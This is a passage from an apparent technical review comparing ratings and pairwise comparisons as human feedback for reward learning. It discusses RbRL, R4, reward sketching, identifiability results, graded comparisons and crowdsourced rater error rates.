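RbRL performed similarly to the comparison method on Cheetah, and similarly or better on the swimmer. The hopping robot learned a backflip with both methods. The researchers watched the best policy from each and thought RbRL's looked more like the backflip they wanted. One of the researchers also trained Cheetah and the swimmer with both methods and got better results from ratings, but in only one run of each.

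Participants found comparisons more demanding and difficult than ratings, and said they felt more insecure and discouraged while making them. They also thought they had done the task better with ratings. But they didn't like either method more. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging, and White and colleagues conclude that the question about liking is less informative than the others.

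The evidence on speed and strain is stronger than the evidence on performance, because it draws on all 20 people, while each performance result comes from six or seven. One participant's RbRL agent on Cheetah also finished with a reward below −10, while all the others finished above 0 and usually above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood the task, and they give a second set of results for the top three on each task, in which RbRL consistently beats comparisons. But they chose this analysis after seeing the scores, and it leaves out four of the seven people, including the one with RbRL's worst result, so it would hide any cases where ratings go badly wrong.

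### How many classes to use

The user study used only two rating classes, so it can't show whether finer grades help. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips of Cheetah on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each. Scales of three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that when there are too many classes, they are hard to define clearly and the ratings become less consistent.

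White and colleagues also ran tests in which a program gave the ratings by dividing the range of true returns into equal parts. On Walker, a two-legged walking robot, more rating classes helped, and five or six beat the comparison method with the same number of answers. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons, but more classes made the results worse. The program's ratings contain no mistakes, so rater confusion can't explain this drop. White and colleagues think the evenly spaced boundaries may have been a poor choice for this task.

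Rose, White and colleagues (2025) give another explanation in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Rating usually happens early in training, when the agent still moves almost at random, so most clips fall into the lowest classes. The more classes there are, the more of them stay nearly empty.

### When nearly every clip is bad

This *class imbalance* is a particular weakness of ratings, because an untrained agent may be rated "bad" almost every time. In a comparison, one clip normally wins and the other loses, however bad both are, so the labels stay balanced. White and colleagues list the imbalance among RbRL's limitations and say that it can also develop later if training is long.

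*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains how imbalanced ratings disrupt learning. Rating-based reinforcement learning usually trains the reward model on small random batches and sets the class boundaries separately for each batch. If 95% of the ratings are "bad", about one batch of 32 in five will contain only "bad" ratings. Such a batch holds no information about where "bad" ends and "ok" begins, but the program still sets the boundaries and updates the model. The model then tends to predict the most common class for everything.

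They make three changes:

- Every batch contains clips from all the classes.
- Rare classes get more weight in the loss.
- An absolute error replaces the cross-entropy loss, which limits the damage from a wrong rating. If the model gives the chosen class a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The absolute error can never exceed 2.

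The third change was made because the ratings came from Gemini, a model that processes images and text, and such models sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture. The first two would presumably also help with human ratings, since the imbalance comes from the agent's behaviour, not the rater.

Low ratings can also be used directly to train the agent. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, White and colleagues (2025), keeps RbRL's reward model but adds a training term meant to push the agent's behaviour away from every clip rated below the top class, and most strongly from those in the lowest class. Comparisons couldn't support this, because the losing clip in a pair may still be good.

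### Tuning RbRL

RbRL has more settings than the comparison method, and Rose and colleagues looked for good values for them using ratings supplied by a program. Values of k near 1 worked well in most cases. The largest single gain came from changing the reward model's activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input. On Cheetah with two classes, this raised the score from 130 to almost 300.

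They also tested a simpler score for step 3, which depends only on how far a segment's return is from the middle of each class:

exp[−k(R̃ − midpoint)²]

The original formula's score equals the new formula's score multiplied by exp(k × width² / 4), where the width is the distance between the class's two boundaries. If all the classes are equally wide, this factor cancels out and the two formulas give the same probabilities. Otherwise, the new formula can put a segment in the wrong class. In the example with six segments, a return of 0.8 is inside the "ok" range of 0.4 to 0.85 but closer to the middle of "good" (0.925) than to the middle of "ok" (0.625), so the new formula makes "good" more likely. Neither formula was consistently better in the tests.

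Rose and colleagues describe their study as work in progress, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Scores also varied a lot between tests. On Walker with two classes and the original formula, RbRL scored between 839 and 923 in the tests of k, but 564 in the tests of another setting when that setting was switched off. Still, their final combination of settings improved on the original RbRL on all three tasks with two classes. The advice about k may not apply to people, because k is supposed to reflect how many mistakes the rater makes and a program's ratings contain none.

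Wu, White and colleagues (2025) criticize the loss itself, arguing in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes. On a numbered scale, a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1, but cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the class the rater chose.

That is true of cross-entropy in general, but RbRL computes its probabilities from a single ordered scale, so a rating further from the predicted class already has a lower probability and therefore a higher loss. In the earlier example, segment B has a normalised return of 0.2, and the model gives "bad" the highest probability. The loss would have been 1.87 if the person had rated the segment "ok" and 5.77 if they had rated it "good".

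One method turns each rating into a number as well as a class, and trains the reward model to predict both. The method learns how much weight to give each prediction. With 2,000 ratings generated by a program, it beat RbRL on six simulated robot tasks. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat an agent trained on the true reward. But a designer without a true reward to check against wouldn't know how many classes to use.

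### R4: ranking the clips instead of setting boundaries

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4 (Ranked Return Regression for Reinforcement Learning), which drops the class boundaries. R4 draws one clip at random from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and checks whether the ranks match the ratings.

With three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2, suppose the program draws clips with ratings of 1, 2 and 0. The reward model predicts returns that put them in positions 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating:

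[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.67

If the model had ranked all three correctly, the loss would be 0.

A slight change in a predicted return usually leaves ordinary ranks the same, which gives gradient descent no direction for improvement. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the returns. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, and one setting of the soft ranking gives 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. The program repeats the draw 64 times for each update.

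Every draw includes one clip from each class, so R4 handles class imbalance automatically. But if a class contains only one clip, that clip appears in all 64 draws, and a single careless rating of it could have a large effect.

The number of classes can also change during training. In the simulated experiments, R4 starts with several classes for poor clips, when there is little else to rate, and later merges them into one "low quality" class.

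### The midpoint objection

Kharyal and colleagues object that RbRL pulls all the clips in a class towards the same predicted return, the midpoint between the class's boundaries, even though one "ok" clip can be nearly good and another nearly bad. In the example with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.85, RbRL's loss for an "ok" clip is lowest at a normalised return of about 0.61. Training therefore lowers the predicted return of a clip at 0.8 and raises that of a clip at 0.45, although both are already in the right class.

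This criticism is fair for the middle classes, but the formula works differently for the top and bottom ones, despite what both papers say about midpoints. The probability of a "bad" rating keeps rising as a clip's predicted return falls to 0, and the probability of a "good" rating keeps rising as the return increases to 1. With two classes there is no pull towards a midpoint, so the objection doesn't explain any of the results of White and colleagues' user study. However, the pull towards the ends can also hide differences between clips in the same class.

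R4's loss doesn't have this pull, and any returns that put the classes in the right order satisfy it. But R4 doesn't learn which of two "ok" clips is better either, because it never compares them. White and colleagues recognise this as a limit of ratings, and suggest starting with ratings and then refining the reward model with comparisons.

### What R4's guarantee covers

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions that minimize R4's loss are exactly those that put all the rated clips in the right order by class. They call this set of solutions *complete* because it includes every reward function that fits the ratings, and *minimal* because it includes no others. The set therefore always includes the person's true reward function. RbRL's solutions may not include it, since the true function might put the "ok" clips anywhere in the range for that class.

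The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the person's true reward, and that the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones. A second proof allows small errors in the ranks. The assumption of error-free ratings is the hardest to accept, because it requires the person to have a fixed reward function and fixed class boundaries in mind and to apply them without mistakes. It would fail for trainers whose standards rise as the agent improves.

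An appendix covers raters who make mistakes. If a clip gets a random rating each time, the loss is lowest when its rank equals its average rating. R4 can then still learn the right order if better clips have higher ratings on average. This analysis leaves out the randomness in which clips the program draws. It also wouldn't help with a rater who is consistently wrong about something, such as one who is always impressed by speed.

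Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the order of the clips that the person rated. Many reward functions may give that order, and they may assign different rewards to behaviour that nobody has rated. Researchers need experiments to find out how well the agent performs.

### R4 against comparison methods

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks, with a program supplying all the feedback. They compared it with RbRL and three methods that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE (2021) lets the agent explore before it receives any feedback and relabels its old experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF (2022) adds altered copies of the clips to the training data. QPA (2024) requests feedback on behaviour close to the agent's current policy.

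Every method got the same amount of feedback, counting one rated clip as equal to one comparison of two clips. This favours the comparison methods, because a person giving comparisons would have had to watch twice as many clips and, judging by the speeds in White and colleagues' study, would have needed about 60% more time. On the other hand, the program rated clips by sorting their returns into up to 17 ranges at first and at least 10 later. Few people could make such fine distinctions without mistakes, and each rating gives much more information than a choice between two clips.

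Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals on three of the six tasks and reached a significantly higher final return on four. They measure speed by the area under the learning curve, and set a significance threshold of p < 0.0125 because they make four comparisons on each task. In their tables, however, R4's speed advantage meets this threshold against all four rivals on only one task, in which a humanoid robot has to stand up.

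The tables show a higher final return for R4 on four tasks, but the p-values look too small. Each method had five runs on each task. The reported averages, spreads and p-values are consistent only if the tests treated about 50 returns per method as independent, but returns from the same run are not independent. This hardly matters on the humanoid task, where R4 scored 537 and no other method scored more than 31. It matters more on a walking task, where R4 scored 737 and QPA 627, with a spread of nearly 200 for each.

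On the two quadruped tasks, both rating methods did much better than the three comparison methods. When the robot had to run, RbRL scored 467 and R4 scored 451, while the best comparison method scored 215. On the other four tasks, RbRL did worse than at least one comparison method, and on two of them it did worse than all three. So R4's results shouldn't be credited to ratings in general, since the way the reward model learns from ratings seems to matter at least as much.

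Unlike the other methods, R4 also collected more feedback early in training and selected a mixture of high-scoring and ordinary behaviour for rating. R4 did about as well without these features on two of three tasks, and adding similar ones to the other methods didn't help them. The features therefore probably explain little of R4's lead.

In another test, the researchers moved some of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10% altered. The errors were as likely to be too high as too low, so they mostly cancelled out. According to the appendix, R4 can handle this kind of error.

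### R4 with eight people

Eight people then rated recorded clips. Seven rated clips of Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward. They could choose how many classes to use, add a class when they saw a clip worse than any before, and skip clips they were unsure about. The researchers trained R4 and RbRL on the same 100 ratings from each person.

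| | R4 | RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final return on Reacher | −27.65 | −44.62 | 0.005 |
| Final return on Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 and RbRL learned from the same ratings from the same people, so only the method of learning can explain the difference. This is good evidence that R4 makes better use of ratings than RbRL does. But the study didn't have people teach by comparing clips, so it can't show whether they would have taught the robots better that way.

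Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging a little over 6. They spread clips very unevenly across these classes, and some put only one clip in a class. RbRL's trouble with imbalance may therefore account for part of R4's lead, and including a version of RbRL with Luu and colleagues' changes would have been useful.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that human feedback captures preferences that the task reward leaves out. The raters could equally have been inconsistent, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it grades the agents by the task reward.

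Participants also reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the survey started only after the first three people had finished, and most of the eight worked in AI or a related field. White and colleagues' participants tried both ratings and comparisons, so their finding that ratings are less of a strain is more informative.

### Reward sketching

A rating of a whole clip doesn't show which part of it was good. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) asked people to rate every moment instead. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, a person moves through a recorded episode of a robot arm and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the robot is to completing the task. The person uses the top of the scale only for moments when the robot has succeeded. One person can rate hundreds of video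 frames a minute this way.

People largely agreed on which moments in an episode were better, but not on how high to draw the curve. One might give 0.3 for grasping a block and another 0.6. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model mainly to rank frames within an episode, rather than to predict their ratings. If one frame's rating was more than 0.2 above another's, the model had to give it a reward at least 0.1 higher. A second rule used the rating scale directly, but only to separate success from failure. The method thus learns mostly from the comparisons that the ratings imply, as Pref-GUIDE later did with GUIDE's recordings.

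The team sketched between 585 and 1,201 episodes for each of three tasks. The reward models then labelled a much larger store of old recordings, and the agents learned from these without moving the robot. In tests under normal conditions, the real robot lifted a block in 80% of attempts and stacked one block on another in 60%, with ten starting positions for each task. It lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 attempts. The first reward models sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong behaviour, so people had to sketch examples of these mistakes and retrain the models, typically two or three times per task.

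Sketching works well for tasks that progress towards a clear end, such as plugging in a USB stick. Cabi and colleagues point out that sketching would be hard to use for walking, which repeats the same movements, or for tasks where speed matters. A single frame of a running robot doesn't show its speed, so a person would have to rate a stretch of movement, as in RbRL and R4.

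## What ratings and comparisons can each express

RbRL and R4 use ratings partly because their designers expect a rating to carry more information than a comparison. White and colleagues argue that a choice between two clips yields only one bit, and that a person comparing two poor clips can't say that both are bad. Kharyal and colleagues repeat both points. Both are true of a plain choice between two clips, but the advantage they give ratings is smaller than it seems.

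### Bits and pairs

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit. A rating on a scale with n classes carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 2 for four classes and 3 for eight.

Suppose a person rates 100 clips and puts 25 in each of four classes. Each clip is now ranked above or below the 75 clips in the other classes, so the ratings order 100 × 75 / 2 = 3,750 of the 4,950 possible pairs. A rating replaces far fewer than 37 comparisons, even though the ratings order about that many pairs each, because most of those orderings follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The 100 ratings carry at most 200 bits, and a comparison carries at most one. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, would put all 100 clips in complete order with at most 573 error-free comparisons,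 including the 1,200 pairs that the ratings leave unordered. In this example, a rating is therefore worth about two to six comparisons.

A rating can carry more information than a comparison, but this advantage depends on how the person uses the scale. With only two classes, a rating carries at most one bit, the same as a comparison. White and colleagues' 20 participants used two classes, so extra information per label can't explain their results.

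Ratings also carry less information when the classes are uneven. Suppose a person rating an untrained agent puts 85 clips in the lowest class and 5 in each of the other three. The ratings then order only 1,350 pairs of clips, and each rating carries about 0.85 bits on average, less than the one bit from an error-free comparison whose outcome the learner couldn't have predicted.

Mistakes further reduce the advantage of ratings. If a person picks the wrong clip in 10% of comparisons, each comparison carries about 0.53 bits. Suppose the same person rates clips using four equally common classes, choosing the right class 70% of the time and each wrong class 10% of the time. Each rating then carries about 0.64 bits, or about 1.2 times as much as a comparison, down from twice as much without mistakes.

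Ratings also can't separate clips in the same class, which matters most late in training, when nearly everything the agent does is rated "good". A person comparing two good clips can still pick the better one or call them equal. White and colleagues acknowledge that knowing two clips are equally preferable may be important for fine-tuning.

### What a rating of "bad" adds

Neither RbRL nor R4 directly gives the agent the information that both clips are bad, although it seems that knowing this should help. RbRL rescales the predicted returns to run from 0 to 1, so adding 5 to the reward for every step would change nothing. R4 uses only the ranks of the returns, which wouldn't change either. In both methods, "bad" affects the reward model only by placing a clip below others that the person rated higher. If the person rates every clip "bad", the reward model has nothing to learn from, whereas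 comparisons would still put those clips in order.

Ratings are useful mainly because they put clips that nobody has compared on a shared scale. Suppose people have compared walking clips with each other and hopping clips with each other, but never a walking clip with a hopping one. Their answers don't show whether the best walk is better than the worst hop, but ratings of the same clips would, as long as the rater used the same standard for walking and hopping.

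Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a set of comparisons links the items that a reward model will later judge. They call this *connectivity*, and prove that learning is easier when it is high and when the gaps between the true scores are large. They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four text datasets, and tested them on examples from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on the dataset with the highest connectivity to the test examples was 78% accurate. Models trained on two datasets with larger score gaps but lower connectivity were 74% and 75% accurate, and the model trained on UltraFeedback was 82% accurate. These results fit the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and the UltraFeedback model had the advantage of being tested on the kind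 of data it was trained on.

Absolute ratings can also help the people running the training. White and colleagues point out that comparisons don't show how close an agent is to what the user wants. An agent may still be terrible even if the user always prefers its latest clips to its earlier ones, and a few ratings would reveal this.

### Rewards that fit the same answers

Some differences between reward functions never show up in the feedback, however much people give. The simplest is a constant c added to the reward for every step, when people only compare clips of the same length. If two clips have k₁ and k₂ steps, the constant changes the difference between their returns by (k₁ − k₂)c, which is 0 when k₁ = k₂. For example, adding 0.1 per step raises the return of a 50-step clip by 2.5 more than that of a 25-step clip. Comparing clips of different lengths could therefore reveal the constant,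 provided people judge a clip by its total reward.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They assume that people judge behaviour by its discounted return. Their "noisy" comparisons contain mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and their "noiseless" comparisons contain no mistakes.

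| Feedback | Changes to the reward that leave the feedback the same |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole episodes | Potential-based bonuses, if the potential is 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential-based bonuses, if all starting states have the same potential |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole episodes | At least those bonuses, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number |
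| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments of any length | Multiplying every reward by the same positive number and, in some tasks, any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves 0 at 0 |

(The table ignores rewards for steps that the agent could never take.)

Noisy comparisons of whole episodes reveal almost as much as exact scores. They leave out only a constant added to every episode's return, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Noisy comparisons of segments reveal the whole reward function, but only because Skalse and colleagues allow segments of any length, including an empty one. Comparing a single step with an empty segment means judging whether the step is better than nothing, which is a good-or-bad rating. Skalse and colleagues leave open what comparisons reveal when segment lengths are limited to a certain range, as they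 are in most experiments with people.

Comparisons from a person who never makes a mistake reveal less than comparisons from one who sometimes does, because error-free comparisons are *ordinal*, meaning that they give only an order. To choose well when outcomes are uncertain, an agent needs *cardinal* information, which includes how far apart the outcomes are.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route for a reward of 2, or a risky route that leads to success or failure with equal probability. If success is worth 3 and failure 0, the risky route is worth 1.5 on average, so the safe route is better. If success is worth 10, the risky route is worth 5 on average and is better. A perfect rater would rank success first, the safe route second and failure last in both cases, so this ranking can't show which route is better. Asking the rater to choose between the safe route and the risky route, before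 its outcome is known, would show this. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between such gambles determine the returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

That analysis doesn't cover ratings in classes, but similar reasoning applies. A perfect rater with fixed standards reveals only which class boundaries each clip is above. The reward model could learn how far a clip is from a boundary only if the rater wavered between two classes.

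### Reading strength of preference from mistakes

The Bradley–Terry formula works backwards as well. If people pick the first clip with probability p, the gap between the two returns is

R₁ − R₂ = log [p / (1 − p)]

A clip that people pick 73% of the time leads by 1, and one that they pick 99.9% of the time leads by about 7. The model therefore infers a larger gap when mistakes are rarer.

This gives the right gaps only if people's mistakes follow the formula. If they followed a normal distribution instead, the gap at 99.9% would be about five times the gap at 73%, not seven times. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

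A more serious problem is that people may make few mistakes because a difference is easy to see, not because it is important. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two examples from language models. In the first, two answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

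They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose each answer. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from many similar pairs. But more data wouldn't solve the problem with the spelling mistake.

### When no set of scores fits

Even if the strength of preferences doesn't matter, the Bradley–Terry model may not describe people's choices, because it requires the odds to multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 4 to 1, which is 80% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no scores for A, B and C can reproduce all three results.

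Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If each pair in the example appears equally often, the best fit predicts that people prefer A to B 59% of the time and A to C 68% of the time. If the A–C pair appears ten times as often as each of the others, the predictions become 56% and 61%. The learned reward therefore depends partly on how often the program showed each pair.

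They also state that the formula holds exactly for some set of scores if the winning and losing answers to a question come from two independent sources. Editing a bad answer to produce a good one breaks this independence, so data made this way may not fit the formula. In a test with 131,072 artificial comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.03 on average when the data fitted the formula and 0.07 when they didn't.

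People can express some preferences by comparing that they couldn't express with any rating scale. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers whichever option is better on two of three features, such as a robot's position, speed and stability. Suppose three robots have these scores:

| Robot | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
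| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on position and stability, B beats C on position and speed, and C beats A on speed and stability. Any ratings that put A above B and B above C also put A above C, so ratings can't reproduce this cycle.

Fitting a reward model to the comparisons loses the cycle too. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this by using no reward and instead looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, that means behaving like each robot a third of the time, as a good rock-paper-scissors player mixes the three moves. Being able to express a cycle is an advantage of comparisons, but the usual method of learning from them doesn't use it.

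### The case for asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons are the wrong kind of data for training language models. They start from three premises:

- A developer wants the model that is best overall, where the value of a model is the sum of how good its answers are across all prompts.
- Training can't make every answer as good as possible, so it has to trade some prompts off against others.
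- The data contain only which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 gives the better answer to a grammar question. One developer cares more about medicine and another cares more about grammar, but they agree on which answer to each question is better. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm given only these comparisons will choose the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model.

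The proof is valid, but it assumes that people make no mistakes. If mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, they would show that the first developer cares more about the medical answer. Whitfill and Slocum's argument therefore depends on their claim that mistakes are a poor guide to importance, and the spelling mistake example supports that claim better than the theorem does. The proof also assumes that the developers compare only answers to the same prompt. Asking them which of the two improvements matters more would reveal the difference between them.

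Some evidence suggests that training makes such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts was higher than at the start.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives another reason why order isn't always enough. Language models usually train with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With this penalty, two reward functions that rank all the answers the same way can lead to different behaviour. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and the penalty has a strength of 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model gives these answers 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, it gives them 49%, 44% and 7% of the time.

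Whitfill and Slocum say ordinary rating scales don't measure how much better one answer is than another, because 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5. They suggest asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected such amounts from five people for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The participants didn't actually pay, and they estimated that naming an amount added 6–10% to the time per pair. One person put the amount at 6.34 for replacing an error code with an explanation of data structures. The amount was 0.13 for replacing one acceptable definition of "nuclear family" with another.

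They then trained language models to match these amounts, using a version of DPO they call CDPO. The first test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a person could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the model that the person preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. This is the best evidence for their argument, because it tests the choice between models directly.

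The other tests provide weaker evidence. CDPO earned 50% more reward than DPO when a program supplied exact differences in reward, but people can't give exact differences. With the real amounts, CDPO chose the preferred answer 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%. When larger amounts counted for more, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%. Both models lost to GPT-4 nearly every time on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with win rates of 5.9% for CDPO and 3.8% for DPO.

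Whitfill and Slocum also claim that the spread of amounts contradicts the Bradley–Terry model because it doesn't follow a logistic curve. But the model uses that curve to describe mistakes about a single pair. It doesn't predict how many pairs in a dataset have large or small gaps.

A payment for replacing one answer with another is still a judgement of two answers, so the argument supports graded comparisons more than rating each answer on its own.

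### Ties and sliders

The simplest graded comparison adds "about equal" to the two usual answers. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, go further and let people move a slider between two robot paths. Each end means a strong preference for the path on that side, and the middle means no preference.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose there are two, speed and smoothness, with weights w₁ and w₂, and path P scores 2 higher than Q on speed and 1 lower on smoothness. P's lead in reward is then 2w₁ − w₂. If the person simply chooses P, the robot learns that

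2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0

which still allows a wide range of weights. If the person moves the slider halfway towards P, the robot learns that

2w₁ − w₂ = 0.5β

where β is the lead at which this person would push the slider all the way. If β were known, only the weights on a single line would remain possible. Wilde and colleagues prove that, with error-free answers to the same questions, the worst possible error is never larger with a slider than with choices.

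In practice, β is unknown and differs from person to person. One person may push the slider to the end for a small improvement, while another saves the end for the largest difference they can imagine. The robot therefore estimates β along with the weights, which lets it adjust for cautious or bold use of the slider as long as each person is consistent. When someone pushes the slider to the end, the robot learns only that the lead is at least β.

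In a driving simulation and two studies with people and a real robot, Wilde and colleagues found that the robot learned more effectively from sliders than from choices. But their method needs a short list of suitable features, so the result may not carry over to a reward model that learns from images or text.

### Graded labels as levels of agreement

Developers of language models often collect graded comparisons and then discard the grades. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) finds that many major open-source projects reduce these comparisons to two or three values before training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's annotators could call an answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", but training treated the first two labels as the same and dropped comparisons with the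 other two.

Liu and colleagues propose turning each grade into a probability. "Slightly better", for example, would mean that 75% of people prefer the first answer. That label becomes 0.75 in the usual loss for comparisons, where a clear win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a clear loss as 0. They assume that for each pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer.

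Under this assumption, finer labels contain less random noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. If labels can only be 0 or 1, 80% of them must be 1, and the variance is 0.16. If ties are allowed, 60% of the labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With steps of 0.25, it could fall to 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that any finer scale that meets their assumption makes a reward model less prone to fit noise than two-way choices do.

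They tested this on two small language models, using another reward model to supply the labels. On a separate benchmark, the first model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with two possible labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The second model's rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with three and stayed there with five. Most of the benefit therefore came from allowing ties. But the reward model's labels met the assumption exactly, so the experiment doesn't show that people's labels would.

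Ties can't replace preferences. When every training pair was a tie, accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, because a model can fit such data by giving every response the same reward. When ties made up between 25% and 75% of the pairs, accuracy on the separate benchmark showed no clear trend.

These labels measure how many people agree, while Whitfill and Slocum's payments measure how much the difference matters. Correcting one spelling mistake is a slight improvement that nearly everybody would prefer. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an annotator shouldn't call the corrected version "slightly better", because that would mean a quarter of people prefer the mistake. Graded labels are useful only if annotators know whether to grade how many people would agree or how much the difference matters.

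### Pooling several people's judgements

The usual objection to cardinal feedback is that people use the same numbers to mean different things. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators rated the harmfulness of content from 0 to 100, and those whose judgements were less consistent gave lower ratings. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The ratings alone don't show whether the less consistent annotators found the content less harmful or used lower numbers for the same opinion.

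Adding up different people's ratings requires their scales to have a common unit, but not a common zero. Suppose Ann rates A at 8 and B at 6, while Ben rates A at 2 and B at 5. B wins by 11 points to 10. If Ben rates everything three points too low, correcting this adds three points to both totals, and B still wins. But if two of Ben's points are worth only one of Ann's, his ratings become 1 and 2.5, and A wins by 9 to 8.5. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) calls scales that share a unit, but not necessarily a zero, "cardinal unit comparable", and distinguishes them from cardinal scales that can't be compared between people at all.

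Whitfill and Slocum avoid most of this problem by assuming that only the developer's preferences count. They still have to combine amounts from five people, so they divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This is reasonable if all five are estimating the same thing in different units. If they have different values, the division gives someone who hardly cares about any of the answers as much influence as someone who cares a great deal. Leaving the amounts in dollars wouldn't be neutral either, because a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

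Comparisons avoid the problem of units, because a person's choice doesn't depend on how they use numbers. But pooling them gives every choice the same weight, however strongly the person feels. It also doesn't distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. If 73% of the choices favour A, everyone may slightly prefer A and sometimes waver, or 73% of people may be sure that A is better and 27% sure that B is. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's.

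A reward model trained on pooled comparisons may not follow the majority. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that this training implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But if everyone compares every pair, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, because all five people prefer B to C. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although A would have scored highest if C had not been in the data.

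## Raters in practice: time, consistency and bias

The value of a rating or a comparison depends on how often people get it wrong and how long it takes them. Most experiments in reward learning can't measure either, because a program supplies the feedback and the researchers decide how many mistakes it makes. The most direct evidence comes from crowdsourcing research, where researchers pay many people small sums to judge images, text or sounds.

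### The same questions, scored and compared

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (a different group from the one behind E-COACH) ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk for *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to a scoring or comparing version of the same questions. Those in the scoring version gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, while those in the comparing version saw items in pairs and picked the one with the higher number.

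To count errors in the same way for both versions, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. A tie counted as half an error. The times are medians for a whole task:

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
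| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
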